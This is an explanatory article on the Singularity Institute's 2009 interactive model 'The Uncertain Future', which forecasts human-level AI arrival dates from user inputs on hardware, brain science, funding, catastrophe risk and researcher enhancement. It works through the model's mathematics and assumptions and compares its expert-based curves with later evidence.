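# The Uncertain Future: the Singularity Institute's interactive model of AI timelines

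## What The Uncertain Future is, who built it and how it is used

The Uncertain Future is an interactive web questionnaire about when human-level AI will arrive. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presented it in 2009. Users estimate, for example, how long computers will keep getting cheaper, when neuroscientists will understand the brain well enough to copy it, and how likely a nuclear war is. The software uses those answers to calculate the probability that someone will have built human-level AI by each year up to 2070.

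Human-level AI here means AI that solves problems, takes initiative and achieves goals as competently as a human, though not necessarily in every domain. The Uncertain Future's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that such a system need not be conscious or have a sense of humor. It might excel at matching patterns across millions of cases but have no charisma.

The model covers possible courses of history from 2010 until human-level AI arrives, a catastrophe strikes or the year reaches 2070. It does not estimate whether AI would be harmful. The builders write in the FAQ that AI would transform the world, since software minds could be copied with all their learning intact and might design still smarter minds, and that the outcome could be catastrophic if the AI lacked human-friendly goals. Neither these views nor the user's own expectations about AI's effects enter the calculation.

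### Origins

Work began in early 2008 with the institute's money, according to *The Uncertain Future Forecasting Project Goes Open-Source* (2011), which announced the release of the code. Much of the first-hand evidence about the site, including its help texts, survives in a third-party copy of the project's files. The README in that copy dates the main development to the summer of 2008. This is consistent with the help texts, where most references have access dates of 8 or 9 August 2008 and a few were added later that year and in 2009.

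*Changing the Frame of AI Futurism* (Rayhawk, Salamon et al., 2009) introduced the project at the 7th European Conference on Computing and Philosophy in Bellaterra, Spain, in July 2009. Its five authors were Steve Rayhawk, Anna Salamon and Michael Anissimov, who listed the institute as their affiliation, and Thomas McCabe and Rolf Nelson, both visiting fellows. The host of an October 2009 talk introduced Salamon as one of the latest additions to the institute's research staff. The README lists two more developers, Bryan Bishop and Michael Blume. Neither list distinguishes the programmers from the people who chose the questions or collected the expert opinions.

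The launch date is uncertain. The README links to a release announcement of 12 December 2009, but the July paper already describes a web application, so a working version may have existed before the announcement. The code was released in February 2011 under the GNU General Public License. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates one GitHub copy to April 2012.

The institute announced its new name on 30 January 2013, according to a press release cited in Wikipedia's article *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, and the front page changed to match. The rebranded page, MIRI's *Visualizing "The Future According to You"*, still tells visitors to install Java 6 or later. The questionnaire is a Java applet, a small program that runs inside a web page. Mainstream browsers have dropped applets, so even where the pages still load, a visitor today would probably need old software to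 get a result.

### The problem the builders saw

Rayhawk and his co-authors begin with the claims of several analysts that human-level AI had a substantial chance of arriving this century, and that its impact would at least match that of the industrial revolution or the appearance of human language. They argue that anyone who sees a non-negligible chance that both claims are true should want the best available tools for connecting present policy with possible outcomes.

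The model's developers thought the existing forecasting tools were poor. Serious forecasts each covered one part of the problem, such as the future price of computing or the progress of chess programs. Long-range writers on AI mostly extended one trend or told one story. Extending a trend fails when the conditions behind it change, and they may change a great deal over sixty years. Telling one story is inadequate partly because many uncertain variables allow a huge number of possible futures, and the best-known futurists each describe only one.

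Stories can also lead people to misjudge probabilities. Rayhawk and colleagues cite 1983 work by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman on the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge a detailed event more probable than a broader event that includes it. For example, a nuclear war between the United States and China over Taiwan can seem more likely than a nuclear war for any reason, although the second includes the first. Experts make this mistake too, and Rayhawk and colleagues write that policymakers usually end up neglecting the large category of "everything else".

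Their remedy was to have people assign a probability to each component and let a program combine them. Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), their example of the older style, gives date ranges without probabilities. They add that for many users, the expected storyline has less than half of the total probability. They give no user data for this, but it is arithmetically plausible, since a story with five independent steps, each 80% likely, has a probability of about 33%.

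Its developers intended the program either to make forecasts from experts' impressions, using a formal model of how events influence one another over time, or to teach users by working from their own beliefs, "the Socratic method meets modern probabilistic reasoning". The public site was the teaching tool, and the experts stayed on as advisers. The developers called it an early trial with many simplifications, and hoped to follow it with a platform where many people could build and connect such models.

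### A user's session

The Uncertain Future's original front page, *Visualizing "The Future According to You"*, divides the session into four parts. The first covers whether human-level AI is possible. The second covers how long AI would take under business as usual, meaning a course of history with no major catastrophe, no large enhancement of human intelligence and no human-level AI yet. The third adds catastrophes. The last, headed *Will Intelligence Enhancement Change the Picture?*, covers methods of making researchers more able.

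In the questions, neuromorphic AI means human-level AI made by copying the brain in software in enough detail, without needing to understand all of how it works. Non-neuromorphic AI is built from a theory of intelligence or from general principles. Moore's law, in the second question, is the historical trend by which the number of transistors that fit cheaply on a chip doubles about every two years. The site uses the term for computing power per dollar.

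| Part | Question | What the user enters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Q1. Is non-biological human-level AI possible in principle? | One percentage |
| 2 | Q2. When will Moore's law level off? | A central estimate and a range |
| 2 | Q3. How much computing power does simulating a human brain take? | A curve |
| 2 | Q4. How much money will the best-funded neuromorphic project have? | A curve |
| 2 | Q5. When will brain science suffice for neuromorphic AI? | A curve over years |
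| 2 | Q6. When will non-neuromorphic AI arrive? | A curve over years |
| 3 | Q7. How likely is a nuclear war that sets AI back by decades? | Risk in 2010 and in 2070, each with a range |
| 3 | Q8. How likely is another disaster on that scale? | The same |
| 4 | Q9.1. When will sequencing a human genome cost under $1,000? | A curve over years |
| 4 | Q9.2. When can laboratories grow healthy eggs and sperm from stem cells? | A curve over years |
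| 4 | Q9.3. How productive will researchers selected as embryos be? | A multiplier with a range |
| 4 | Q9.4. How many such future researchers will parents conceive each year? | A range at the start and another 50 years on |
| 4 | Q9.5. How much will other forms of enhancement speed up science? | A multiplier with a range |

The user sets most answers by dragging a curve on a graph. Five results appear along the way, and The Uncertain Future's *Uncertain Future Math* has an entry for each: the probabilities of neuromorphic AI, AI of either kind, a major disaster, AI once enhancement has sped up research, and a disruption to civilization.

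Each question has a panel of expert opinion beside it. A typical entry gives a claim, the implication that the builders draw from it and a reference. Many entries also have a button that loads a ready-made answer, with a caption saying that the program has loaded "our interpretation" of the expert's view. The interpretation often goes well beyond what the expert said. For the first question, a button loads 90% under Stephen Hawking's name, but the passage from Hawking argues only that electronic circuits could be as intelligent as brains and contains no number. Jeff Hawkins, the author of *On Intelligence*, gives a reason for thinking that non-neuromorphic AI will come before the neuromorphic kind, and his button loads a curve centered on 2050. In the copied files, the button under a prediction by the roboticist Hans Moravec mistakenly credits the views to John McCarthy, one of the founders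 of AI research.

### Reading the curves

Most of the curves are log-normal, meaning that the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. This shape suits uncertainty that spans orders of magnitude, such as uncertainty about the computing power needed to simulate a brain, for which the site's buttons center on values from about 10^14.5 to 10^19.3 operations per second. The builders argue in the FAQ that adding many independent random terms produces a bell curve, while multiplying many independent random factors produces a log-normal one, and that uncertainty about technology is often of the second kind.

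The program counts dates in years from 1950 because, as *A5 Math* explains, serious work on AI began around then. On question 6, for example, the button for the philosopher Nick Bostrom loads a median of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, both in base-10 logarithms of years since 1950. Ten to the power 2.0 is 100, so the median falls in 2050. One standard deviation up or down multiplies or divides those 100 years by 10^0.2, about 1.58, which gives 2108 on the late side and 2013 on the early side. The late side stretches further, as it does in every log-normal curve. For the probability of AI before 2033, the program uses the logarithm of 83 years, about 1.92, which is 0.4 standard deviations below the median. About 34% of the area under a bell curve lies below that point, so the probability is about 34%.

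In 1998, Bostrom gave superintelligence by 2033 a probability of less than 50%. The builders' 34% is consistent with that, but so is any figure below 50%, and Bostrom was writing about superintelligence, not one particular kind of human-level AI. The curve as drawn also puts about 13% before 2010, though those years had already passed without human-level AI when the site appeared. About 35% lies beyond 2070, where the model stops.

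The starting year also affects the curve. If the count began in 1900, a curve with the same median and the same early mark of 2013 would have its late mark at 2099 instead of 2108. This shift is small compared with the disagreements among experts. Users cannot correct for it because the program lets them set only a curve's center and width. The builders refused requests for more freedom, arguing that extra parameters would complicate the model without making it much more realistic.

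### Probabilities without data

The Uncertain Future's FAQ treats probabilities as betting odds, meaning how much a person would risk for a given gain if the claim proved true. A skeptic may doubt that a probability for the invention of human-level AI means anything, since nobody has frequency data on it. The builders answer that people act on such probabilities whether or not they state them. For example, someone crossing a road looks out for cars and not for falling anvils, without having counted how often anvils fall.

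The builders appeal here to the Dutch book theorems, which show that someone whose odds violate the laws of probability can be led into bets that are sure to lose money overall. Suppose a woman gives 60% to AI arriving by 2070 and also 60% to its not arriving by then. By her own odds, she should pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if AI arrives and 60 cents for another that pays a dollar if it does not. She spends $1.20 and gets back $1 either way. The theorems give a reason to make one's numbers consistent, but a user can fill in the whole questionnaire consistently and still be decades out.

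In the FAQ, the builders write openly of people who "just make up probabilities". They warn mainly against overconfidence and advise users to widen every curve, because they regard too much doubt as the safer error. Someone who gives an event a 5% chance and later learns that it deserved one in a million should not be very surprised, but someone who gives it one in a million should almost never learn that it deserved 5%. The builders also warn about anchoring, the pull of a recently seen number on a guess. Users who start from the site's default curves will probably move them too little. The expert buttons must have the same effect, since they supply a finished answer in one click. The builders also suggest retaking the questionnaire later, because averaging guesses made at different times can improve them.

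### Does estimating piece by piece help?

The builders make a modest case for splitting the question into parts. They write that two ways of reaching an answer are better than one, and that if a user's overall hunch differs wildly from the figure the program calculates, at least one of them is wrong. The user may have combined the parts badly in their head, in which case the program helps. But the hunch may also rest on information that none of the parts captured, and the builders concede that it is then not obvious which estimate to prefer.

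Whether the assembled figure is more accurate than a direct guess depends on how the errors in its parts are related. Suppose the answer is the product of four quantities, and a typical guess at each is off by a factor of ten. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the product is typically off by a factor of about 100. If they are all in the same direction, as when a user is too optimistic about every technology, the product is off by a factor of 10,000. A direct guess might be more accurate in either case.

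In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala argued on theoretical grounds that predictions of when AI would arrive should be poor. They examined 95 such predictions and found that the experts contradicted one another. This is a reason to distrust a confident overall hunch, but it isn't evidence that piecewise estimates are better. A proper test would compare the two methods on questions whose answers later became known, and the 2009 paper reports no such test.

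The builders also argue that when two people disagree about the date of AI, the questionnaire can show them which assumptions they disagree on. For example, Bob and Jane might give identical answers except on question 3, where he loads Kurzweil's figure for the computing power of a brain and she loads Bostrom's. The two figures differ by a factor of about 63,000. Bob and Jane then have to argue about how finely a simulation must copy the brain, which neuroscientists can investigate long before anyone builds an AI.

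## How the model turns hardware, money and knowledge into a date for AI

The model's first result is the probability that someone will have built neuromorphic AI by a given year. *A5 Math* sets three conditions: AI must be possible in principle (P1), the best-funded project must have enough hardware (P2), and researchers must know enough about the brain to copy it (P3). The builders assume that neuromorphic AI exists as soon as all three conditions hold. For 2030, this gives:

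Prob(neuromorphic AI by 2030) = Prob(P1) × Prob(P2 in 2030) × Prob(P3 in 2030)

The assumption leaves no time to build the AI. If neuroscientists supply the last missing piece in 2030, a team has a working AI that same year. A user who expects the engineering to take ten years can allow for it only by entering later dates elsewhere.

### Possibility and brain science

P1 does not change over time. The builders compare it to dice that the gods roll before history starts, making AI either permanently possible or permanently impossible. The user chooses the odds. P1 caps the probability of neuromorphic AI, so a user who enters 5% will never see more than 5%, however good the hardware becomes.

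Apart from Hawking's 90%, the ready-made answers in The Uncertain Future's help text are very low. The philosopher John Searle gets 5%, for his 1980 argument that running a program is not sufficient for thinking. The physicist Roger Penrose, who traces consciousness and creativity to quantum effects in the brain, gets 1%. So do Michael Denton, William Dembski and others, who deny that a digital computer can simulate a brain. Searle's 5% is doubtful because his argument concerns whether a program really thinks, while the site's definition of human-level AI requires only that it solve problems and achieve goals.

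P3 does change over time. The user sets a log-normal curve over the year when brain science becomes sufficient, and the probability that this has happened by year t is:

Prob(P3 by t) = Φ((log₁₀(t − 1950) − μ) / σ)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Kurzweil's button sets μ to 1.8976 and σ to 0.04, which puts the median in 2029. For 2030, the logarithm of 80 years is 1.9031, or 0.14 standard deviations above μ, so P3 has a probability of 0.55. The builders also describe P3 as dice that the gods keep rolling, with odds that vary by year. On Kurzweil's setting, the chance that brain science becomes sufficient in a given year, if it hasn't already, rises from about 3% in 2020 to about 12% in 2030.

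The Uncertain Future offers three other curves for brain science. Henry Markram of the Blue Brain project, an attempt to simulate the brain in biological detail, believed in 2008 that he could model a complete human brain within ten years, and his curve centers on 2018. Another curve, centered on 2030, rests on a 2007 experiment in which researchers simulated a crude version of half a mouse brain, with 8 million neurons, at a tenth of real speed. The builders infer that a human brain simulation may be feasible "within a few decades or less", but their curve puts about two-thirds of its probability between 2023 and 2038, a narrow range given that they advise others to widen their curves.

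The fourth curve represents the doubts of the neurobiologist Steven Rose, as reported by the science writer John Horgan. Rose suspects that the brain also computes through genetic, hormonal and other processes, above and below the level of neurons. The builders take this to mean that nobody will ever get the software right. A log-normal curve cannot represent "never", because it always reaches 100% eventually, so the button under Horgan's name sets a curve centered on 2266. This puts the probability before 2070 below one in ten million, which is effectively "never" within the model's horizon.

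### The efficiency threshold

Whether the hardware suffices depends on computing power per dollar (V1), the money that the best-funded project has for computers (V2) and the computing power that neuromorphic AI needs (V3):

Prob(P2) = Prob(V1 × V2 > V3) = Prob(V1 > V3 / V2)

The ratio V3 / V2 is the efficiency threshold. If a brain simulation needs 10^15 operations per second and the project has $100 million, or 10^8 dollars, each dollar must buy at least 10^7 operations per second. Since V2 and V3 both follow log-normal curves, dividing one by the other means subtracting one bell curve from another. The logarithm of the threshold therefore has these parameters:

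mean = μ₃ − μ₂, standard deviation = √(σ₃² + σ₂²)

The means subtract, but the uncertainties always add.

V2 and V3 are unknown but stay the same throughout a run of history. A project with $100 million in 2015 still has $100 million in 2065, even if brain simulation has begun to look like a good investment. Only V1 changes over time, so any change in P2 comes from Moore's law.

The Uncertain Future's *How much money will be available for the most well-funded neuromorphic AI* lists four possible budgets for computers. The lowest is $1 million or less, on the argument that most AI researchers work on specific projects with near-term results. If neuroscientists keep doubting that anyone can model the mind, the leading project might have $10 million, similar to what Blue Brain had received. A wealthy backer such as Microsoft's Paul Allen might provide $30 million, about as much as the spaceplane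 SpaceShipOne received. The highest is $500 million, from a program on the scale of the $3 billion Human Genome Project.

The two ready-made answers for computing power are much further apart. Kurzweil's estimate of 10^14 to 10^15 operations per second comes from attempts to reverse-engineer the auditory cortex and cerebellum, and The Uncertain Future converts it to 14.5 ± 1 in base-10 logarithms. The setting labelled Bostrom is 19.3 ± 3, centered on the computing power needed to simulate a whole brain in real time at Blue Brain's level of detail. In the passage from his work, Bostrom does not claim that human-level AI requires so much detail. The wide spread partly allows for this by leaving a 16% chance that about 10^16.3 operations per second would be enough.

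### How Moore's law levels off

The user's answer to question 2 sets a ceiling on computing power per dollar. In the model, hardware improvement slows gradually as it approaches this ceiling, which fits the arguments in The Uncertain Future's help text. Gordon Moore said in 2005 that transistors were approaching the size of atoms and had 10 to 20 years left before they reached a fundamental limit. The builders infer an S-shaped curve from this. Ilkka Tuomi expected too little consumer demand for ever faster chips, which would also flatten the trend slowly.

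The height of the ceiling is uncertain because the date when growth ends is uncertain. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, the rate in the help text, five more years of growth raise the ceiling about tenfold. A bell curve over the end date therefore becomes a log-normal curve over the ceiling. In possible histories where the ceiling is below the efficiency threshold, the project never gets enough hardware.

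Moore's own button gives the lowest ceiling, with a median of 8.97. The button for Pat Gelsinger of Intel, who predicted in 2008 that the doubling would continue through 2029, loads a median of 11.71. Kurzweil's is the highest, at 16.09, because he argues that a new technology takes over whenever an old one nears its limit. The help text gives no units for these medians, so we can rank the three views but can't convert the values into years.

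### A worked example for 2030

Suppose a user sets P1 to 0.9 and loads Kurzweil's setting for brain science, which makes P3 0.55. Suppose also that the base-10 logarithm of computing power per dollar has a median of 7, that of money has a median of 8, and both have a spread of 0.5. These are round numbers for illustration, and the log-normal curve for computing power per dollar is a simplification, because the model uses a more complicated curve before the ceiling.

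Kurzweil's setting for the power needed, 14.5 ± 1, gives a median threshold of 14.5 − 8 = 6.5. The median available power per dollar is 0.5 above that. The combined spread is √(0.5² + 0.5² + 1²), or about 1.22, so the margin is 0.41 standard deviations and P2 is 0.66. The product is 0.9 × 0.66 × 0.55, or 33%. With the Bostrom setting, P2 falls to 0.08 and the product to 4%.

| Power needed | Other change | P2 | Neuromorphic AI by 2030 |
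|---|---|---|---|
| 14.5 ± 1 | None | 0.66 | 33% |
| 14.5 ± 1 | $10 million instead of $100 million | 0.34 | 17% |
| 14.5 ± 1 | $500 million instead of $100 million | 0.84 | 42% |
| 14.5 ± 1 | 100 times more power per dollar | 0.98 | 49% |
| 19.3 ± 3 | None | 0.08 | 4% |
| 19.3 ± 3 | 100 times more power per dollar | 0.23 | 11% |
| 19.3 ± 1 | None | 0.0002 | 0.01% |

The last row combines Bostrom's median with Kurzweil's narrower spread, and the 4% falls almost to zero, so nearly all of it came from the user's uncertainty about the estimate.

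The rows with 100 times more power per dollar are closer to real hardware, even that of 2008. The Uncertain Future's help text implies that a PlayStation 3, which cost a few hundred dollars, performed about 2.5 × 10^11 operations per second, or well over 10^8 per dollar. Under Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power, hardware is then hardly an obstacle, and the answer depends mostly on brain science.

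This calculation has no separate growth rate for better algorithms. If programmers could run the same brain simulation with a tenth of the computing power, P2 in the first row would rise from 0.66 to 0.89 and the product to 44%. But V3 cannot fall during a run of history. To account for such an improvement, a user can enter a lower V3 from the start, which treats the improvement as available in 2010, or move the arrival dates for brain science and non-neuromorphic AI. Bio Anchors, a later forecasting model, by contrast has a separate rate for algorithmic progress.

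### The second route

For non-neuromorphic AI, the user enters an arrival date directly, with no separate questions about hardware, money or theory. The ready-made curves imply these probabilities:

| Button based on | Median year | By 2030 | By 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec on the brain's computing power | 2020 | 88% | Over 99% |
| Moravec on robots "before 2050" | 2040 | 15% | 99% |
| Hawkins | 2050 | 17% | 79% |
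| Bostrom | 2050 | 31% | 65% |
| Hofstadter | 2098 | 0.4% | 18% |
| McCarthy | 2150 | 2% | 13% |

The first row turns a statement about hardware into a date for AI. Moravec estimated that the brain performs about 10^14 operations per second, and the builders conclude that the supercomputers of 2008 could simulate a brain "if we had the necessary knowledge". Neither claim gives a date for that knowledge. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter said that AI still had a very long way to go, and an 18% chance by 2070 is a fair reading of that.

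McCarthy's curve is harder to defend. In 2002 he said human-level AI might take five years or 500, though he doubted it would take as long as 500. The builders say such uncertainty calls for wide bounds, "but not too wide". Their curve gives only a 5% chance of AI before about 2043, and a 0.3% chance before 2007, when McCarthy's five years would have ended. If he instead meant a 5% chance of AI within five years and a 5% chance that it would take more than 500, the median would be 2127 and the probability by 2070 would be 29%, about twice what the button gives.

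The Uncertain Future's *A6 Math* combines the two routes by adding their probabilities and subtracting the chance that both succeed, which would otherwise count twice:

Prob(AI) = Prob(neuromorphic) + Prob(non-neuromorphic) − Prob(neuromorphic) × Prob(non-neuromorphic)

Combining the 33% from the worked example with the 31% from Bostrom's curve gives 0.33 + 0.31 − 0.10, or 54%, for 2030. This figure is based on the productivity of today's researchers. The Uncertain Future's *A9 Math* describes the later adjustment for more productive ones.

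The formula has a flaw, at least as the builders document it. Question 1 asks whether any non-biological human-level AI is possible, but the answer affects only the neuromorphic route. If a user loads Searle's 5% for question 1 and Bostrom's curve for question 6, the neuromorphic route shrinks to about 2%, but the combined probability for 2030 is still 33%. The user has then given AI a 5% chance of being possible and a 33% chance of existing by 2030, the kind of inconsistency that the builders warn against in their Dutch book argument. Applying the answer to question 1 once to both routes would give about 3%. For a user who enters 90% for question 1, the same correction lowers the combined probability only from 54% to 51%.

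### The independence assumption

Multiplying P2 by P3 is correct only if the two are independent, meaning that learning about one would not change the user's estimate of the other. The Uncertain Future's builders admit that independence is unrealistic. If a working simulation has to copy individual neurons, it will need both more computing power and better brain scans than if a coarse copy is enough. Users may also be too optimistic about all technologies at once. The builders conclude that their model gives too little probability both to very early AI and to long stagnation.

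The possible error is large. In the worked example, P2 is 0.66 and P3 is 0.55. If they moved together perfectly, every future with enough brain science by 2030 would also have enough hardware, and the chance of both would be 0.55 instead of 0.36. Multiplying by 0.9 gives about 50% instead of 33%.

Correlation between the two routes has the opposite effect, because a second route helps most when it succeeds where the first fails. If the neuromorphic route stays at 33% and the other at 31%, but their successes overlap as much as possible, the combined probability is 33% instead of 54%. A user therefore cannot correct for the assumption of independence by moving the final figure up or down.

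Rayhawk and colleagues describe a formalism that could represent such links, called a continuous-time Bayes net. A Bayes net is a diagram in which arrows show which variables directly influence which others. In the continuous-time version, variables can change state at any moment, at rates that depend on the states of the variables that influence them. For example, the level of detail that a simulation requires could have arrows to both the hardware and the brain science. The documented calculation for the two routes has no such arrows. It is a very simple special case that only multiplies and adds separate probabilities. The builders also fixed the structure in advance, so a user who believes that two answers are linked cannot enter that belief.

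### How the forecasts have held up

Markram's forecast of a working copy of a human brain by 2018 failed. The curve under his name gave a 75% chance that the necessary brain science would exist by the end of 2026, while Kurzweil's gave 39%. Kurzweil's date of 2029 has not yet arrived.

Engineers have meanwhile built large computers that are neuromorphic in a different sense, with circuits that work somewhat like neurons but do not copy a brain. The largest have just over a billion neurons and 100 billion connections, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, while the human brain has 100 trillion connections. If the number of connections doubled every 18 months, closing that thousandfold gap would take about 15 years. This would meet only the hardware condition, because engineers would still have to know how to wire the connections.

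Funding has come closer to the site's higher estimates. eeNews Europe's *World’s largest neuromorphic supercomputer aims at 10bn neurons* describes a planned machine in a European project costing €1 billion over a decade. The model's builders assumed that a program like the Human Genome Project would spend a sixth of its money on computers. At that share, the European project would spend about €170 million on them.

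Moore's prediction of a slowdown between 2015 and 2025 looks more accurate than Gelsinger's prediction of steady doubling through 2029. The Shape of Code (2025), a software engineering blog, fitted a straight line to 9,161 processor benchmark results from 2017 to 2024. On that line, performance rises by the same amount each year, so each doubling takes longer than the last. ARIA, a British research funding agency, goes further, saying that exponential growth in hardware "has now clearly ended", though it was arguing for investment in new kinds of computer. Neither source measures computing power per dollar on the specialized chips that run most AI, which is closer to what the model needs.

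Hawkins's prediction that non-neuromorphic AI would come first has held up better than the dates for brain simulation. Developers build the leading AI systems of 2026 by training neural networks on large amounts of data, without copying a brain in detail.

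## How catastrophes and enhanced researchers change the date

The combined probability of AI assumes business as usual. The rest of the questionnaire accounts for catastrophes that could stop research before anyone builds human-level AI, and for biotechnology that could produce more able researchers who build it sooner.

### The risk of catastrophe

Question 7 covers nuclear war, and question 8 covers everything else that could set AI research back by decades or centuries, such as runaway climate change, an engineered plague, economic collapse or a world government that restricts technology. The user enters annual risks for 2010 and 2070, and the program fills in the years between.

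*A8 Math* treats the annual risk as a rate and adds up the rates over time:

Prob(disaster by year T) = 1 − e^−(sum of the annual rates up to T)

The button for Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford, loads a median risk of nuclear war of 1% a year. The button for the astronomer Martin Rees loads 0.5% a year for other disasters. If both risks stay constant, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for sixty years is 0.99^60, or 55%, and the chance of avoiding other disasters is 0.995^60, or 74%. The chance of reaching 2070 without either is therefore about 40%, ignoring the possibility that AI arrives first and stops the model.

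The other buttons differ widely. One draws on a survey of security experts by Senator Richard Lugar. Another represents Richard Heinberg, who expected oil shortages to end technological progress. A third represents Chris Nelson, who compiled a history of failed predictions of the apocalypse.

| Button | Disaster | Median annual risk in 2010 | In 2070 | Chance by 2070 at the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
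| Hellman | Nuclear war | 1% | 1% | 45% |
| Lugar | Nuclear war | 0.75% | 0.5% | 31% |
| Heinberg | Other | 2% | 0.5% | 48% |
| Rees | Other | 0.5% | 0.5% | 26% |
| Bostrom | Other | 0.2% | 0.2% | 11% |
| Nelson | Other | 0.002% | 0.002% | 0.1% |

The last column leaves out the user's uncertainty about the annual risk. The program represents this uncertainty with a variable called "disaster-proneness", which it sets once for each possible history, so a world that is surprisingly prone to nuclear war in 2010 is still surprisingly prone in 2070. Hellman's button has a range of about 0.2% to 5% a year, and averaging over that range raises the chance of nuclear war by 2070 only slightly, from 45% to 48%. Bostrom's range is proportionally much wider, from 0.01% to 4%, and the same averaging raises his 11% to 23%. Following the builders' general advice to widen every curve therefore raises the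 estimated chance of disaster when the annual risk is small.

### Where the risk estimates came from

Hellman's 1% was a judgment, higher than the risk he had calculated. In 2008, he analyzed one way nuclear deterrence could fail and estimated its risk at 0.02% to 0.5% a year. He called this a lower bound because it left out every other way. According to Vice, he already preferred 1% at the time.

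Hellman (2020), in *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, gave a simpler argument for an annual risk of 1%. If the risk were 10% a year, the world would have had less than one chance in 500 of getting through the previous sixty years without a nuclear war. If it were 0.1%, current policies could continue for about a thousand years before one occurred, which seemed too optimistic to him. That leaves 1% as the nearest power of ten, with a range of 0.3% to 3%. Over the model's sixty years, that range gives a 16% to 84% chance of nuclear war.

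More recent forecasts are lower. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 forecasters with strong track records for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The experts' median was 5% and the forecasters' was 1%, or about 0.25% and 0.05% a year. The site's question covers only the worst wars, and a war that killed 10 million people would not necessarily delay AI by decades, so the answer to the site's question should be even lower. A 2022 tournament that Williams and colleagues also list asked a question closer to the site's, whether nuclear weapons would reduce the human population by at least 10%. The experts' median for 2100 was 8%, or about 0.1% a year, but there were only twelve of them.

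Replacing Hellman's 1% with 0.25% raises the chance of reaching 2070 without either kind of disaster from 40% to 64%.

The site's help text wrongly says that Rees put the odds of human extinction this century at 50%. Rees (2007), in *The Energy Challenge*, gave civilisation a 50% chance of reaching 2100 without "a disastrous setback". In an interview, Vision's *Our Fragile Future*, he denied that he was predicting the end of the world. He had in mind a setback as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war.

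Rees's actual claim suits question 8 better than the misquotation does, because the question is about setbacks. But his 50% covers all risks, including nuclear war, which question 8 excludes, so a user who loads both Hellman and Rees counts nuclear war twice. The annual rate of 0.5% is also too low. A 50% risk over a century is about 0.7% a year, while 0.5% a year adds up to only 39%. The builders may have divided 50 by 100, or they may have lowered the figure to leave out nuclear war.

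### Disaster or AI first

*A10 Math* combines the probabilities of disaster and AI with the same formula that the model uses for the two routes to AI. The result is the probability that either AI or a disaster has disrupted business as usual by a given year. A user whose result for 2070 is 90% doesn't know how much of that comes from AI and how much from disaster.

The order of events matters because a disaster in 2030 would prevent or delay an AI that researchers would otherwise have built in 2050. Suppose a user is certain that AI will arrive in 2050 unless a disaster comes first. With annual catastrophe risks of 1% and 0.5%, the chance of reaching 2050 without a disaster is 55%. If the date is 2030 instead, the chance is 74%, because there are twenty fewer years in which a disaster could happen. The documentation is unclear about whether the model adjusts for this. The Uncertain Future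 describes catastrophe as one of the inputs to the final probability of AI, but the detailed mathematics for that probability has no catastrophe term.

### Selecting embryos over several generations

Four of the five enhancement questions concern iterated embryo selection, a proposed technique that repeats selection among embryos over several laboratory generations. Carl Shulman (2009), in *What is multi-generational in vitro embryo selection?*, described it for the site's FAQ in five steps:

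1. Scientists collect embryonic stem cells from donors, as few as four or as many as hundreds, who between them carry all the desired genetic variants.
2. They turn the stem cells into eggs and sperm.
3. They fertilize the eggs in the laboratory.
4. They read the relevant genes of each fertilized egg.
5. They keep the eggs with the most desired variants, discard the others and return to step 2.

Natural reproduction takes at least 16 to 18 years per generation because a child must reach sexual maturity. In iterated embryo selection, the next generation can begin as soon as scientists turn the chosen cells into new eggs and sperm. According to the EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection*, this could in theory raise heritable traits by several standard deviations in a fraction of one human childhood.

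Shulman expected the fourth step to be cheap. He wrote that reading all the necessary genes would probably cost less than a dollar per fertilized egg, at $0.002 per base pair. But a dollar at that price buys only 500 base pairs, fewer than most genes contain. The estimate could hold for checking a few hundred known variants, but scientists would first have to find them. According to the site's help text, the strongest of six genes linked to intelligence in a 2007 study explained 0.4% of the variation between people, and finding most of the rest might require the genomes of hundreds of thousands or millions of people.

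*History of Iterated Embryo Selection* traces the idea to a 1998 paper on animal breeding by Haley and Visscher, who called it "whizzogenetics". Other researchers almost entirely forgot their proposal. Shulman later came up with the idea independently, and his name for it caught on.

### Counting research years

The model measures the effect of enhancement in research years. One research year is the amount of research that 100,000 unenhanced researchers do in one calendar year. The Uncertain Future's *A9 Math* describes a calculation that amounts to this:

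Research years done in year T = A × (100,000 + sum of B × E) / 100,000

B is the number of selected future researchers conceived in a given year, and E is how many ordinary researchers each of them is worth. The sum covers every year up to T − 20, because the model assumes people start contributing to research at 20. A is the effect of all other enhancement, such as drugs and brain implants, on everyone's productivity. It starts at 1 in 2010 and changes gradually until 2070.

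Suppose there are 100,000 ordinary researchers, and parents conceive 10,000 selected researchers each year from 2025 to 2030, each as productive as two ordinary ones. The first group starts work in 2045 and raises the rate of research to 1.2 times the base rate. By 2050 all six groups are working and add the equivalent of 120,000 ordinary researchers (60,000 × 2), which raises the rate to 2.2 times the base. If other enhancement has also made everyone 50% more productive by then, the rate is 3.3 times the base.

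Without that extra 50%, the selected researchers add 27 research years by 2070. For 2070, the model therefore uses the probability that the business-as-usual curve gives for 2097. On Bostrom's curve for non-neuromorphic AI, this raises the probability of AI by 2070 from 65% to 80%. An AI that would otherwise have arrived in 2070 arrives in late 2057.

The model never counts children conceived after 2050, because they would turn 20 after it ends. Enhancement therefore has to begin early to have much effect.

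### The enhancement inputs

The buttons for E set its value for fifty years after the $1,000 genome. The button for the journalist Malcolm Gladwell, who argued that extra intelligence matters little above a certain level, makes each selected researcher worth about 1.3 ordinary ones. A button based on the heritability of IQ gives 2, and the one for the psychologist David Lubinski gives 100, with a range from 3 to over 3,000.

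Lubinski's evidence does not support an answer of 100. He and his colleagues followed 380 people who had scored in the top 0.01% on tests before age 13, and found that by their mid-thirties they had done about as well as graduates of leading American science programs. The study didn't compare either group with the average scientist, which is the comparison needed to answer the question.

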